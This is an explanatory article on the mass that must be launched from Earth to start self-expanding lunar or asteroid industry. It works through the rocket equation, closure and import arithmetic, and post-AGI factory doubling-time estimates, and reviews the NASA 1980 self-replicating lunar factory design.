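# How much must be launched from Earth before space industry can build itself

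## The question and the ideas it rests on

Space industrialisation from local material means sending a limited set of machines to the Moon, an asteroid or another planet, and having them make most of what is needed after that from the rock and sunlight there. Engineers worked on the idea seriously in the 1970s, and NASA ran a summer study on it in 1980. Interest has recently revived among people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, because an industry with machine workers might spread off Earth very fast. How fast depends partly on how many tonnes must be launched from Earth before the process can run on its own.

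*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that an expanding civilisation should send a small payload and let it build everything else on arrival. Given time, energy and equipment that makes more equipment, the paper argues, it becomes possible even to dismantle a planet, and it proposes Mercury. By comparison, rockets lift a few thousand tonnes a year from Earth. They launched a record 3,194 tonnes of payload in 2025, according to *Satellite statistics*, a running tally by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell on Jonathan's Space Pages. Everything now in Earth orbit, working or dead, totals a little over 17,500 tonnes, according to the European Space Agency, ESA (2026).

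The two pictures are compatible if the first shipment is small enough. Both 10 tonnes and 10,000 tonnes are negligible next to a planet, but 10 tonnes fits on a few rockets, while 10,000 tonnes would take up more than three years of the world's entire payload traffic just to reach orbit, and several times that to reach the Moon.

### Why mass from Earth costs so much

Low Earth orbit is the region a few hundred kilometres up where space stations and most satellites circle. Reaching that height is easier than reaching the sideways speed needed to stay there, nearly 8 kilometres per second, at which a spacecraft keeps falling around the Earth without hitting it. People often describe the difficulty of leaving a body's surface as climbing out of a gravity well. Earth's well is deep, the Moon's is much shallower, and an asteroid has almost none.

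Engineers measure the climb in delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft has to make. The rocket equation connects delta-v to mass:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass of the rocket with full tanks and m₁ its mass with empty ones. The logarithm is there because a rocket has to accelerate the propellant it has not burned yet. The mass ratio m₀/m₁ therefore grows exponentially with delta-v, and doubling the delta-v squares the ratio. The web note *rocket equation* works through the case of low Earth orbit. Reaching it takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a good hydrogen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The ratio is a little over 8, so propellant makes up 88 percent of the mass at launch. The other 12 percent has to cover the tanks, engines and structure as well as any cargo.

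Every large rocket drops empty tanks on the way up, which helps, but the astronaut Don Pettit still puts useful payload at under 2 percent of a rocket's mass on the pad (*Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*). Better engineering seems unlikely to fix this soon, since the Saturn V and the space shuttle were both about 85 percent propellant at launch despite very different designs (Scientific American, *Escaping the Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*). Reusable rockets make each flight cheaper but don't change the rocket equation.

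Reaching the Moon takes more launch mass than reaching low Earth orbit. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), each tonne landed near the Moon's poles requires about 4 tonnes in low Earth orbit. Most of the difference is propellant for the rest of the trip. Engineers call this multiplier the gear ratio. If payload makes up 2 percent of a rocket's mass on the pad, landing one tonne of machinery on the Moon takes a 200-tonne rocket.

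Pettit concludes that outposts will never thrive if people bring everything from Earth. The obvious things to stop bringing are propellant, air, water, bricks and cement, which are needed by the hundred tonnes and valued only for their bulk.

### Local material, and machines that make machines

Lunar soil is rich in some of the elements industry needs and poor in others. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of the 1980 summer study, gives the average composition of soil from the lunar maria, the dark plains. By mass, it is about 41 percent oxygen, 20 percent silicon, 13 percent iron and 7 percent aluminium, but it contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, 55 of hydrogen and 14 of copper. Oxygen and the raw materials for structural metal and glass are therefore abundant, while those for plastics, lubricants and ordinary wiring are scarce. Ice at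 the lunar poles, which the 1980 team could not count on, would supply hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. Asteroids could fill other gaps, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that lunar and asteroid material together would supply everything a self-copying machine needs.

The idea of a self-copying machine goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In one version, the machine floats in a sea of spare parts. It follows an instruction tape to pick out the parts it needs and assemble a duplicate of itself, then copies the tape into the duplicate. The logic is sound, but the parts are ready-made, and a lunar factory would have only soil. The 1980 team tried to solve this problem by designing a 100-ton factory that would land, unpack itself over a year, and then enlarge itself or build complete copies for other sites.

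Industry on Earth does not grow by self-replication in this strict sense; car plants, for example, do not build other car plants. For this reason, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, drop the term "self-replicator" and plan for a network of specialised sites that trade with one another. One laboratory on the Moon might hold all the lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips, and ship chips to the other sites. The choice affects the tonnage because a self-contained replicator has to carry every capability it depends on, including chip-making, and reproduce them all in every copy. A network needs each capability only once, but it also needs transport between sites and enough customers to keep an expensive plant busy.

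Three terms are central to either arrangement, and a joiner's workshop can illustrate them. Suppose the whole workshop weighs a tonne. The joiner can make 950 kilograms of it from timber growing nearby, including the benches, racks, clamps and tool handles. The other 50 kilograms, made up of saw blades, plane irons and screws, must come from a town. The seed is the equipment that starts things off, here the first fitted-out workshop. Closure is the share of its own equipment, by mass, that the trade can make from local materials, here 95 percent. The import stream is the continuing supply of blades and screws from the town. Fitting out one new workshop takes only 50 kilograms of imports, but when a hundred workshops each fit out another, they need 5 tonnes.

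NASA's team asked whether full closure is possible by considering how many extra parts a factory would need in order to make each of its parts. If each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the list never ends. If the average is below one, the list is finite and the factory can close. Earth's economy evidently does close, since machines on Earth make all the other machines. But a finite list can still be enormously long, which could mean a very large shipment. The team wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy", and much of the later disagreement about shipment sizes stems from that unknown.

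Authors also count closure differently. Parts that only Earth can make are usually called "vitamins". In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), a single probe carries enough of them for 3,000 robots, and the design counts as 100 percent closed until they run out. If closure is measured by mass and the stockpile is counted as an import, it is below 100 percent from the first day.

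A factory can have high closure and still need large imports. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a space factory sized to build one solar power satellite a year. It would take in 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth, mostly parts for klystrons, the vacuum tubes that generate the satellite's microwave beam. Earth's share is only about 3 percent, but 4,900 tons is more than the total payload the world's rockets launched in 2025. This is not closure in the strict sense, because the factory makes satellites rather than more factory equipment.

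### What automated labour would change

Besides supplying its own matter, a factory has to meet two other conditions that NASA's team set. Energy closure means having enough power of the right kind, and information closure means being able to direct all the work. If people on Earth supervise the machines, the factory is still importing information.

Early plans relied heavily on this import. The L5 factory's crew rotated between the facility and Earth, according to the National Space Society's copy of the article. In the 1980s the physicist Gerard O'Neill estimated that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people before it could pay its way, a figure that Metzger and colleagues cite as the reason nobody built one. People need food, air, shielding and a way home, all of which have mass.

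Remote control removes the need for a crew on site, but signal delay limits where it can be used. Metzger and colleagues start with robots that operators on Earth drive through a simulated copy of the work site, to cope with a round-trip delay of about 2.5 seconds. They expect this to work on the Moon, with a workforce on Earth that grows along with the lunar industry, but not in the asteroid belt, where the delay is far longer. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) also proposes operators on Earth for the Moon. For Mercury, Mars or the asteroids, it proposes a team of astronauts that has to grow as the factory does.

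AGI would remove that requirement. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a system able to do every remote job can also operate robots, which factories can make like any other product, so the number of workers stops limiting growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the same loop, in which an industrial base extracts materials, builds and expands without human labor, and mention solar farms in space as one possible result.

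Both arguments are about Earth, though, and apply only partly to space. Binder's growth estimate rests on US government tables covering 402 industries that already run and buy from one another, while a seed on the Moon would have only a handful. Automated labour supplies the information but does not relieve the shortage of copper and chips, except where clever designers find ways to need less of them. They might find many, but someone has to work out how many before the claim that AGI will solve the problem can be converted into a launch mass in tonnes.

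*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a 7 July 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that such work is missing. It says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes three steps. The first is to pick one technology and define it concretely, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself and sends the copies on. The second is to fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. The third is to estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need.

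The method builds on exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits without claiming that anyone can yet build it. One of its successes came in 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples to show such successes, and that the failures might make the record look worse. Armstrong and Sandberg, who use the method, acknowledge a deeper weakness, which is that showing a device is compatible with physics is much easier than showing that people could plausibly develop it. For example, they assume that their replicator, the part of a star probe that copies itself, has a mass of 30 grams, but they give 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit, about 17 million times as much.

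Epoch AI also argues that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something, a billion smarter ones could too. This is its reply to the objection that nobody can model superintelligence. The argument can set an upper limit on the seed mass needed, but not a lower one. A detailed design that closes at 100 tonnes would show that 100 tonnes is enough, and better engineers could only lower the figure. Failing to find a 10-tonne design would be much weaker evidence that 10 tonnes is too little, because better engineers might still find one.

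The only public example of its method that Epoch AI could think of is Binder's work on energy after AGI, which also concerns Earth.

### Three masses that people confuse

It is easy to quote the wrong mass, even from a worked-out design. Seed mass is the mass of the starting equipment at the working site. Total imports are everything that arrives from Earth after that. Earth-launched mass is what rockets must lift to low Earth orbit to deliver both, including the propellant for the onward trip. It is the only one of the three that can be compared with launch statistics.

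In the plan from Metzger and colleagues, the first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes, but the total landed on the Moon over the whole build-up is 12 tonnes if the industry deliberately works at half speed, or 41 tonnes if it grows as fast as it can. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, so the proportions matter more than the exact values. The imports and the bottom row below come from simple arithmetic, using the gear ratio of 4.

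| Tonnes | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed mass | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Later imports | 4.3 | 33.3 |
| Total landed on the Moon | 12 | 41 |
| Earth-launched mass | 48 | 164 |

*A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (Tolley, 2017), a popular account of this plan, gives the initial payload as "a mere 8 tonnes". That is right for the first shipment, and Tolley mentions the electronics that follow it. But readers will remember the 8 tonnes, and rockets have to lift between six and twenty times that much in total.

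The import row also assumes closure. In this plan, the Moon eventually makes all of its own chips, so deliveries from Earth end and can be totaled. In a variant where it never does, Metzger and colleagues find that the mass of imported chips grows exponentially along with the industry. Total imports then have no limit, so the useful figure is tonnes imported per year.

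## How a seed grows, and why closure matters more than starting size

An industry that makes its own equipment grows the way savings do at compound interest, because each new machine joins the work of making more. Suppose a seed of mass M₀ doubles every T years and finds everything it needs on site. After t years its mass is

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

and it reaches a target mass M after

t = T × log₂(M / M₀)

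The logarithm counts doublings. A seed 100 times heavier starts about 6.6 doublings ahead, and under this formula it has no other advantage. Simple arithmetic gives the time needed to reach a million tonnes of equipment:

| Seed (tonnes) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6 | 83 years | 16.6 years | 17 months |
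| 100 | 13.3 | 66 years | 13.3 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 50 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 33 years | 6.6 years | 7 months |

Sending 10,000 tonnes instead of 100 saves 6.6 doublings. That is less than seven months if the industry doubles every month, but 33 years if it doubles every five years.

The heavier seed also takes longer to launch. At a gear ratio of 4, a 10,000-tonne lunar seed requires 40,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, which is about twelve and a half years of the world's payload launches at the 2025 rate. At that rate, the heavier seed saves time only if the industry takes more than about two years to double.

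The two lunar scenarios from Metzger and colleagues fit the same logarithmic relationship. Their half-speed industry ends up about 100 times smaller than the full-speed one, but they estimate the resulting delay at only eight years. Growing 100-fold in eight years implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years.

An older proposal, quoted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's 2004 survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, starts with less than 50 tons of equipment. After seven doublings, the plants would process about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. If each doubling took two months, the shortest time proposed, all seven could take 14 months. But the proposal describes its first plants as only partially self-replicating, and the doubling formula doesn't account for anything they cannot make.

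### The price of incomplete closure

Let c stand for closure, so that each new tonne of equipment contains (1 − c) tonnes from Earth. Growing from M₀ to M then takes a total of

E = M₀ + (1 − c) × (M − M₀)

tonnes from Earth. The next table works this out for a 100-tonne seed that grows to a million tonnes on the Moon.

| Closure | Later imports (tonnes) | Total from Earth (tonnes) | Earth-launched mass (tonnes) |
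|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40,000 | 40,100 | 160,400 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 400 |

At 96 percent closure, starting with a 10-tonne seed instead of a 100-tonne one reduces the mass launched from Earth by 86 tonnes. Raising closure to 97 percent reduces it by about 10,000 tonnes. Imports from Earth outweigh the 100-tonne seed until closure passes 99.99 percent.

This formula does not include the doubling time, so if AGI halved it, the industry would still need 40,000 tonnes, but rockets would have half as long to deliver them.

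The imports are also concentrated at the end. Half of the growth happens in the last doubling, so about 20,000 of the 40,000 tonnes have to arrive then, within a single year if the industry doubles yearly. Low closure therefore adds little imported mass early on and a great deal later. An industry with 80 percent closure until it weighed 10,000 tonnes, and 99.9 percent from then on, would need about 3,100 tonnes from Earth in all, a thirteenth of what a constant 96 percent requires.

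*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* favours building up local industry over time instead of landing a complete factory. It reports modelling that suggests this approach reduces launch mass by more than a factor of ten.

How much closure the industry needs depends on its target size. Metzger and colleagues conclude that it needs full closure because imports would otherwise grow exponentially, but 99.9 percent would probably be good enough for a million tonnes. For a billion tonnes, 99.9 percent closure would mean importing a million tonnes, and plans that start with the Moon and end with dismantling a planet involve far more than a billion tonnes.

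### When deliveries cannot keep up

Rockets can deliver only so much in a year. Let g be the growth rate, which equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time. An industry of mass M adds gM tonnes of equipment a year, and for that it needs g(1 − c)M tonnes of imports. If deliveries cannot exceed L tonnes a year, exponential growth ends at about

M = L / (g × (1 − c))

From then on the industry adds L/(1 − c) tonnes a year however large it becomes, so its growth is linear. Suppose rockets can land 1,000 tonnes a year on the Moon. That would take 4,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, more than the whole world launched in 2025. A 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly would then grow as follows.

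| Closure | Mass at which growth turns linear | Time to reach 1,000,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 36,000 tonnes | 47 years |
| 99% | 144,000 tonnes | 19 years |
| 99.9% | 1,440,000 tonnes | 13.3 years, because it gets there before the limit applies |

Faster machines help little at 96 percent closure. An industry that doubles every month reaches the limit after five months, at about 3,000 tonnes. It then adds 25,000 tonnes a year, the same as the slower industry, and takes 40 years instead of 47.

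Wear increases the need for imports, because replacement machines need imported parts too. Binder's series of essays on growth after AGI, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses US government figures in which equipment typically depreciates by 10 to 20 percent a year and structures by 2 to 4 percent. Some of that depreciation is obsolescence, so physical wear is slower. Still, if a tenth of all equipment wears out each year, a million-tonne industry with 96 percent closure has to import 4,000 tonnes a year to maintain its size. With the same wear and closure, an industry receiving only 1,000 tonnes a year would stop growing at 250,000 tonnes, where replacements use up every delivery. Salvaging the imported parts from worn-out machines would raise that limit.

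Closure measured by equipment mass also leaves out consumables. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) considers a settlement that learns to make all it needs of one product. Deliveries of the finished product fall to zero, but 16.1 tonnes a year of feedstock and plant support still come from Earth, about 16 percent of the earlier traffic. A factory that prints parts from powder made on Earth could likewise meet all local demand but would stop working when the powder ran out. The lunar industry in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* avoids one such dependence by recycling all its chemical reagents.

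### Why the seed cannot shrink indefinitely

If the doubling formula were the only consideration, an absurdly small seed would be the best choice. A one-kilogram seed would need about 30 doublings to reach a million tonnes, only 17 more than a 100-tonne seed.

The formula breaks down there because equipment comes in whole machines. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) states that full closure requires the factory to make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. The minimum seed mass is therefore the combined mass of the smallest working version of each machine this requires, plus their power supply. Below that mass, the industry cannot grow without imports.

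A seed needs enough capacity as well as every kind of machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits NASA's 1980 study with separating three requirements. Qualitative closure means the factory can make all its parts, quantitative closure means it can make enough of them, and throughput closure means it can make them fast enough. A seed with one small lathe might have qualitative closure but lack throughput closure, because everything else would have to wait for the lathe. Designers would then have to add lathes, which would make the seed heavier.

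*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, from the same NASA study, proposes finding and closing the gaps by iteration. Closing a gap usually means adding a process, so higher closure tends to require a larger starting size. *Space Development and Space Science Together* compares a factory at 80 percent closure with a version at 100 percent, which would be more massive because it would need a wider range of manufacturing processes.

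The closure formula shows when the extra mass is worth sending. Suppose an additional plant weighs 10,000 tonnes and raises closure from 96 to 99.9 percent. It would save about 39,000 tonnes of imports if the industry grew to a million tonnes, but less than 400 tonnes, far below its own mass, if the industry grew only to 10,000. The right seed mass therefore depends on how large the industry has to become.

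Two ways to get closure with less extra mass are to simplify the products and to make the machines smaller. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues for simple designs made from a few common minerals, chosen so that each material can do several jobs.

A commenter on the third part of Binder's series, who had analysed a self-copying machine shop, argued that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller. The commenter settled on N = 5 and got a doubling time of about five weeks. Objects five times smaller in each direction weigh 125 times less, so the seed would also be much lighter. The commenter acknowledged that ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors do not follow the rule, which is a problem for a lunar factory because much of its work is melting rock.

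### How fast an automated industry might double

The best-known estimates of doubling time after AGI are for factories on Earth. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) makes two rough calculations, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

They first compare the value that factories add each year with the value of the factories themselves. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that added value went into new factories, the capital would double in about two years. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of robot labour, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate that doubling would take a year or less.

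Their other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the productivity does $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar do not accept five months as a doubling time, because today's robot prices spread the cost of a factory over many years. An industry doubling this fast would have to build factories in weeks and recover their cost in months. After correcting for this and for cheaper cognitive labour, they again get a doubling time of about a year, but they give this method less weight.

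They call the work a rough note, and its time estimates are not fully consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while an appendix gives "a few years".

*The Industrial Explosion* also expects growth to speed up. Based on experience curves in other industries, it estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, a 100-tonne seed would reach a million tonnes in under six years, instead of 13 at a constant rate. Eventually, it suggests, doublings could take days or weeks, since fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. One commenter asked why engineered systems couldn't grow faster than organisms. The opposite doubt seems at least as serious, because machines may grow more slowly if they have to manufacture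 parts such as ball bearings, which flies and rats don't need.

Binder does a more careful version of the factory calculation, using 398 of the industries in the US government tables. The method looks for the fastest growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The list x contains the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the worn-out equipment it replaces, and K the stock of equipment it needs. With one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D)/K. If a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, g is 0.5 a year and the doubling time is 1.4 years.

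For the whole US economy, with everything reinvested and no new technology beyond automation, the doubling times in years come out as follows.

| Costs included | Present working hours | Wartime-style operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

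The third part of Binder's series lets the economy change its methods to suit cheap labour, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Part of the gain comes from returning to older methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more workers than a modern one but used less equipment per ton of steel, which is an advantage once robots do the work. A seed might likewise weigh less with old-fashioned machines and many robots than with modern automated machines. However, the tables measure equipment in dollars, and a cheap machine can be very heavy.

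Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Binder illustrates this with an economy whose equipment produces at a rate r but has to wait a time τ before new equipment starts work. Its growth rate satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of one year, equipment that produces its own value every year doubles in about 15 months. Equipment ten times as productive still takes about five months to double, because most of the time is spent waiting.

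Energy also limits growth. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its manufacture consumed. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels cannot exceed one divided by that time. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* raised this as an objection to Davidson and Hadshar's faster scenarios. Another replied that nothing in physics requires a payback time of a year, citing duckweed, a water plant that can double within days.

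In the fourth part of the series, Binder finds that the solar power sector takes about 1.6 years to reproduce itself with current technology, which rules out doubling times much under 1.1 years. Binder then designs a minimal system of thin panels that last one year instead of twenty-five. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, this system generates the energy needed to build it in about 10 days. After accounting for factories and transport delays, Binder estimates that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This limit accounts only for energy, and Binder says that robots and chips might well be slower because their supply chains are longer.

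Commenters on the first part of the series also worried most about chips. One argued that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the equipment and that more factories could make up for long lead times, but had not studied the matter in detail.

Evidence from actual factories only partly supports "about a year". Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that output of humanoid robots has been doubling every 6 months, from a tiny base of about 16,000 a year. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, has been doubling about every 8 years. Based on wartime mobilisations, they think a surge in demand could bring doubling times for mature kinds of robot down to 10 to 16 months. New factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most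 Western countries. These figures assume human managers and workers, so AI might achieve faster growth, but those workers can order almost any component from an existing supplier.

An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, but planning a launch mostly requires knowing what is possible.

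### What changes on the Moon

Binder writes that the calculated growth rate holds for any economy using these production processes, including one built from scratch. The math is correct, but the equation assumes 100 percent closure, which a lunar seed would have to achieve first.

The second part of Binder's series includes a model that seems closer to the lunar case, in which an outside economy invests in an automated sector that also grows by itself. Cutting that investment from 13 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent delays the first doubling of total output from about five years to about twelve. The delay is only seven years for a 130-fold cut because it grows logarithmically, as it does when the seed is made smaller. In that model, however, the sector can already make everything it needs, so outside investment speeds growth but isn't required for it. On the Moon, without full closure, every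 new machine would need some cargo from Earth, and a 130-fold cut in cargo would lower the limit on exponential growth 130-fold.

The same part of the series shows that an economy grows more slowly at first if it starts with the wrong mix of equipment. The US has too few machine-tool makers and metal producers for rapid growth, so its energy output takes roughly four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Designers could in principle give a seed the right mix from the start, but they would need a table like the US one for lunar industry, and the data for it do not exist yet.

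The calculation almost entirely omits air and water. Its tables record purchases, and factories don't buy the air they use to burn fuel and cool motors. The tables include water, but at Earth's prices. On the Moon, both have to be manufactured. Lunar factories also need equipment that no American factory has, to radiate their heat into space.

Binder's fast solar design depends on Earth in several ways, including its use of polymer film. Based on Binder's material totals, each gigawatt contains about 3,700 tonnes of carbon. If lunar soil contains 100 parts per million of carbon, supplying that much would take all the carbon in 37 million tonnes of soil. But a lunar version could leave out the moisture barriers, and it would get stronger sunlight with no clouds.

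The nights are a bigger problem. Away from the poles, they last about two weeks, some 30 times as long as a night on Earth. If battery mass grew in proportion, the energy payback time of Binder's most compact design would rise from 4 days to about two months. The batteries also need air. For this reason, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* favors nuclear fission using lunar resources, but the seed would then also have to build a nuclear industry.

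Mining common metals looks less worrying. When Binder assumes that iron and similar ores need 20 times as much mining equipment, the doubling time rises only from about 11 months to 13. Scarce metals such as copper are harder to extract. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals instead of forming their own ore, and Binder cites estimates that extraction then takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The copper concentration in the soil of the lunar maria is about a seventieth of that threshold. A lunar industry would use aluminium for most of its wiring, as Binder suggests for Earth if copper runs short, and would import or do without the rest.

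The Moon does have one clear advantage over Earth. Nobody lives there to consume what is produced, so an unstaffed lunar industry could reinvest all its output. Binder estimates that an economy on Earth would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and people consumed the other half.

A doubling time of one year looks optimistic for the first lunar industry if it uses familiar kinds of machine, and five years would not be surprising. Doubling in months would require machinery designed for the Moon from the beginning, and probably much trial and error on site. Early growth may depend less on the machines than on deliveries from Earth, because a furnace that needs a replacement part only Earth can make cannot be repaired until the next delivery arrives.

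## Published designs for the seed, from thousands of tonnes to twelve

Between 1977 and 2013, published figures for the equipment needed to start an industry in space fell from about 3,000 tons to under 8. Machines became lighter and smarter, but much of the fall came from designers planning for the first shipment to do less. The figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each one includes.

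### From construction crews to a starting kit

Gerard O'Neill and his collaborators first planned to use human crews. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1977 proposal for a lunar supply base of less than 1,000 tons, which 25 people would set up in four months and 10 would then maintain. Studies of how industry would grow from there assumed about 3,000 tons of equipment from Earth. They included only limited "bootstrapping", O'Neill's term for industry making some of its own components.

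Earlier studies without bootstrapping had concluded that 90 to 96 percent of the factory's mass could come from lunar sources. NASA's 1980 team gives the same range, but only as the closure attainable in specific kinds of non-replicating manufacturing. The range is poor evidence of how much a growing industry would have to import because, as with the L5 News satellite factory, this is not closure in the strict sense.

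Between 1978 and 1980, O'Neill's Space Studies Institute held workshops on the smallest plant that could turn lunar material into pure elements. Preliminary estimates put the mass of several types of partially self-replicating factory at 15 to 107 tons, with a doubling time of 90 days. O'Neill's cost estimates fell from hundreds of billions of dollars to well under $10 billion. Participants expected operators on Earth to control most of the work by radio, but did not think a machine could replace the repairman in every situation.

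O'Neill never favoured full closure. In the 1990 proposal for a seed of less than 50 tons, the machines copy only their heavy, repetitive parts, because the complex ones are light and cheap to lift. Such partial self-replication moves much of the tonnage from the first shipment to later ones. An analysis in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* assumes that each copy of a manufacturing facility weighs 58 tonnes, that 10 percent of this mass comes from Earth, and that each generation takes three months. On these figures, the 15 copies made in the first year need 87 tonnes of imports, already more than the original facility weighs. After two years there are 255 copies, and the imports total about 1,480 tonnes.

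### The 100-ton factory of 1980

NASA's summer study was an attempt to eliminate both the crew and most of the imports. Its factory starts as a disc 120 metres across, covered by a canopy of solar cells that extends over the whole site. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry the soil to chemical plants, which separate the minerals and leach them with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast parts from basalt, iron and aluminium and finish them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts. The mining robots return the waste to the inner edge of the pit, where paving robots can build over it, so the factory spreads outward over its own landfill. The study gives masses in metric tons.

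| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 | – |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.0 | 16 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
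| Solar canopy | 22.0 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

Chemical processing accounts for most of the uncertainty in mass and uses nearly all the power. The paving robots and canopy, which provide the floor and roof, together weigh 34 tonnes. The lower total also seems to leave out electronics, since it allows only 137 kilograms for fabrication, while the team lists 3 tonnes for an electronics plant in brackets.

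Improvements in computers since 1980 could cut the seed's mass by no more than 2.2 tonnes, the mass of its computer. The whole seed needed 272 billion bits of memory, about 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card.

The team chose the 100-ton figure rather than calculating it from this list, partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could land and lay between the workshops' 15 to 107 tons and an earlier 433-ton design for an interstellar probe. NASA's former administrator had also used the figure in public. The only physical reason was that some subsystems were close to the size below which they stop scaling down smoothly. For example, the smallest practical acid-leach plant of the chosen type weighs about a tonne, and the design has two of 1.25 tonnes each. The detailed estimates later fell on both sides of 100 tons, which the team took as tentative evidence of feasibility.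 It called the design a proof of principle and the numbers crude.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up the design separately, describe the one-year replication time as a trial value. It is also a working year, which NASA's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops at night. The seed therefore takes two calendar years to set itself up and another two to double. Later accounts tend to omit this distinction. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), for instance, says the factory can duplicate itself in a year.

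NASA's own text says that output could reach about a million tons a year in "just 10 years", which is 20 by the calendar. It also depends on what the team called fast exponential growth. In ordinary doubling, each factory builds its own copy, and output after ten working years is 51,200 tons a year. In the fast version, all the existing factories work together on the next one, so the time to reach N factories is

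T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, the formula multiplies the number of factories by about 2.7 every working year instead of 2, and gives 1.24 million tons a year after ten working years. It appears to leave out the set-up year that the ordinary calculation includes. Including that year would delay every figure by one working year.

The team aimed for a seed that could make all its own components, and tested this by asking whether lunar soil contains enough of each element. Freitas and Zachary define an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil a factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

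R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that processing recovers, assumed to be 93 percent for every element. Maria soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so if the machinery is 0.1 percent copper, the factory needs about 75 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. If it extracts every element from the same soil in turn, the scarcest one determines how much it has to dig.

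The ratio for full closure depends heavily on what the machines contain. The factory's recipe has 18 elements and needs a ratio of 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. A recipe based on everything US industry consumed in the 1970s has 84 elements and needs a ratio of 2,984, or almost 300,000 tonnes of soil. In every case, ratios between 2 and 14 were enough for more than 90 percent closure. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 percent and import the rest. That makes sense for one factory but much less sense for a very large industry.

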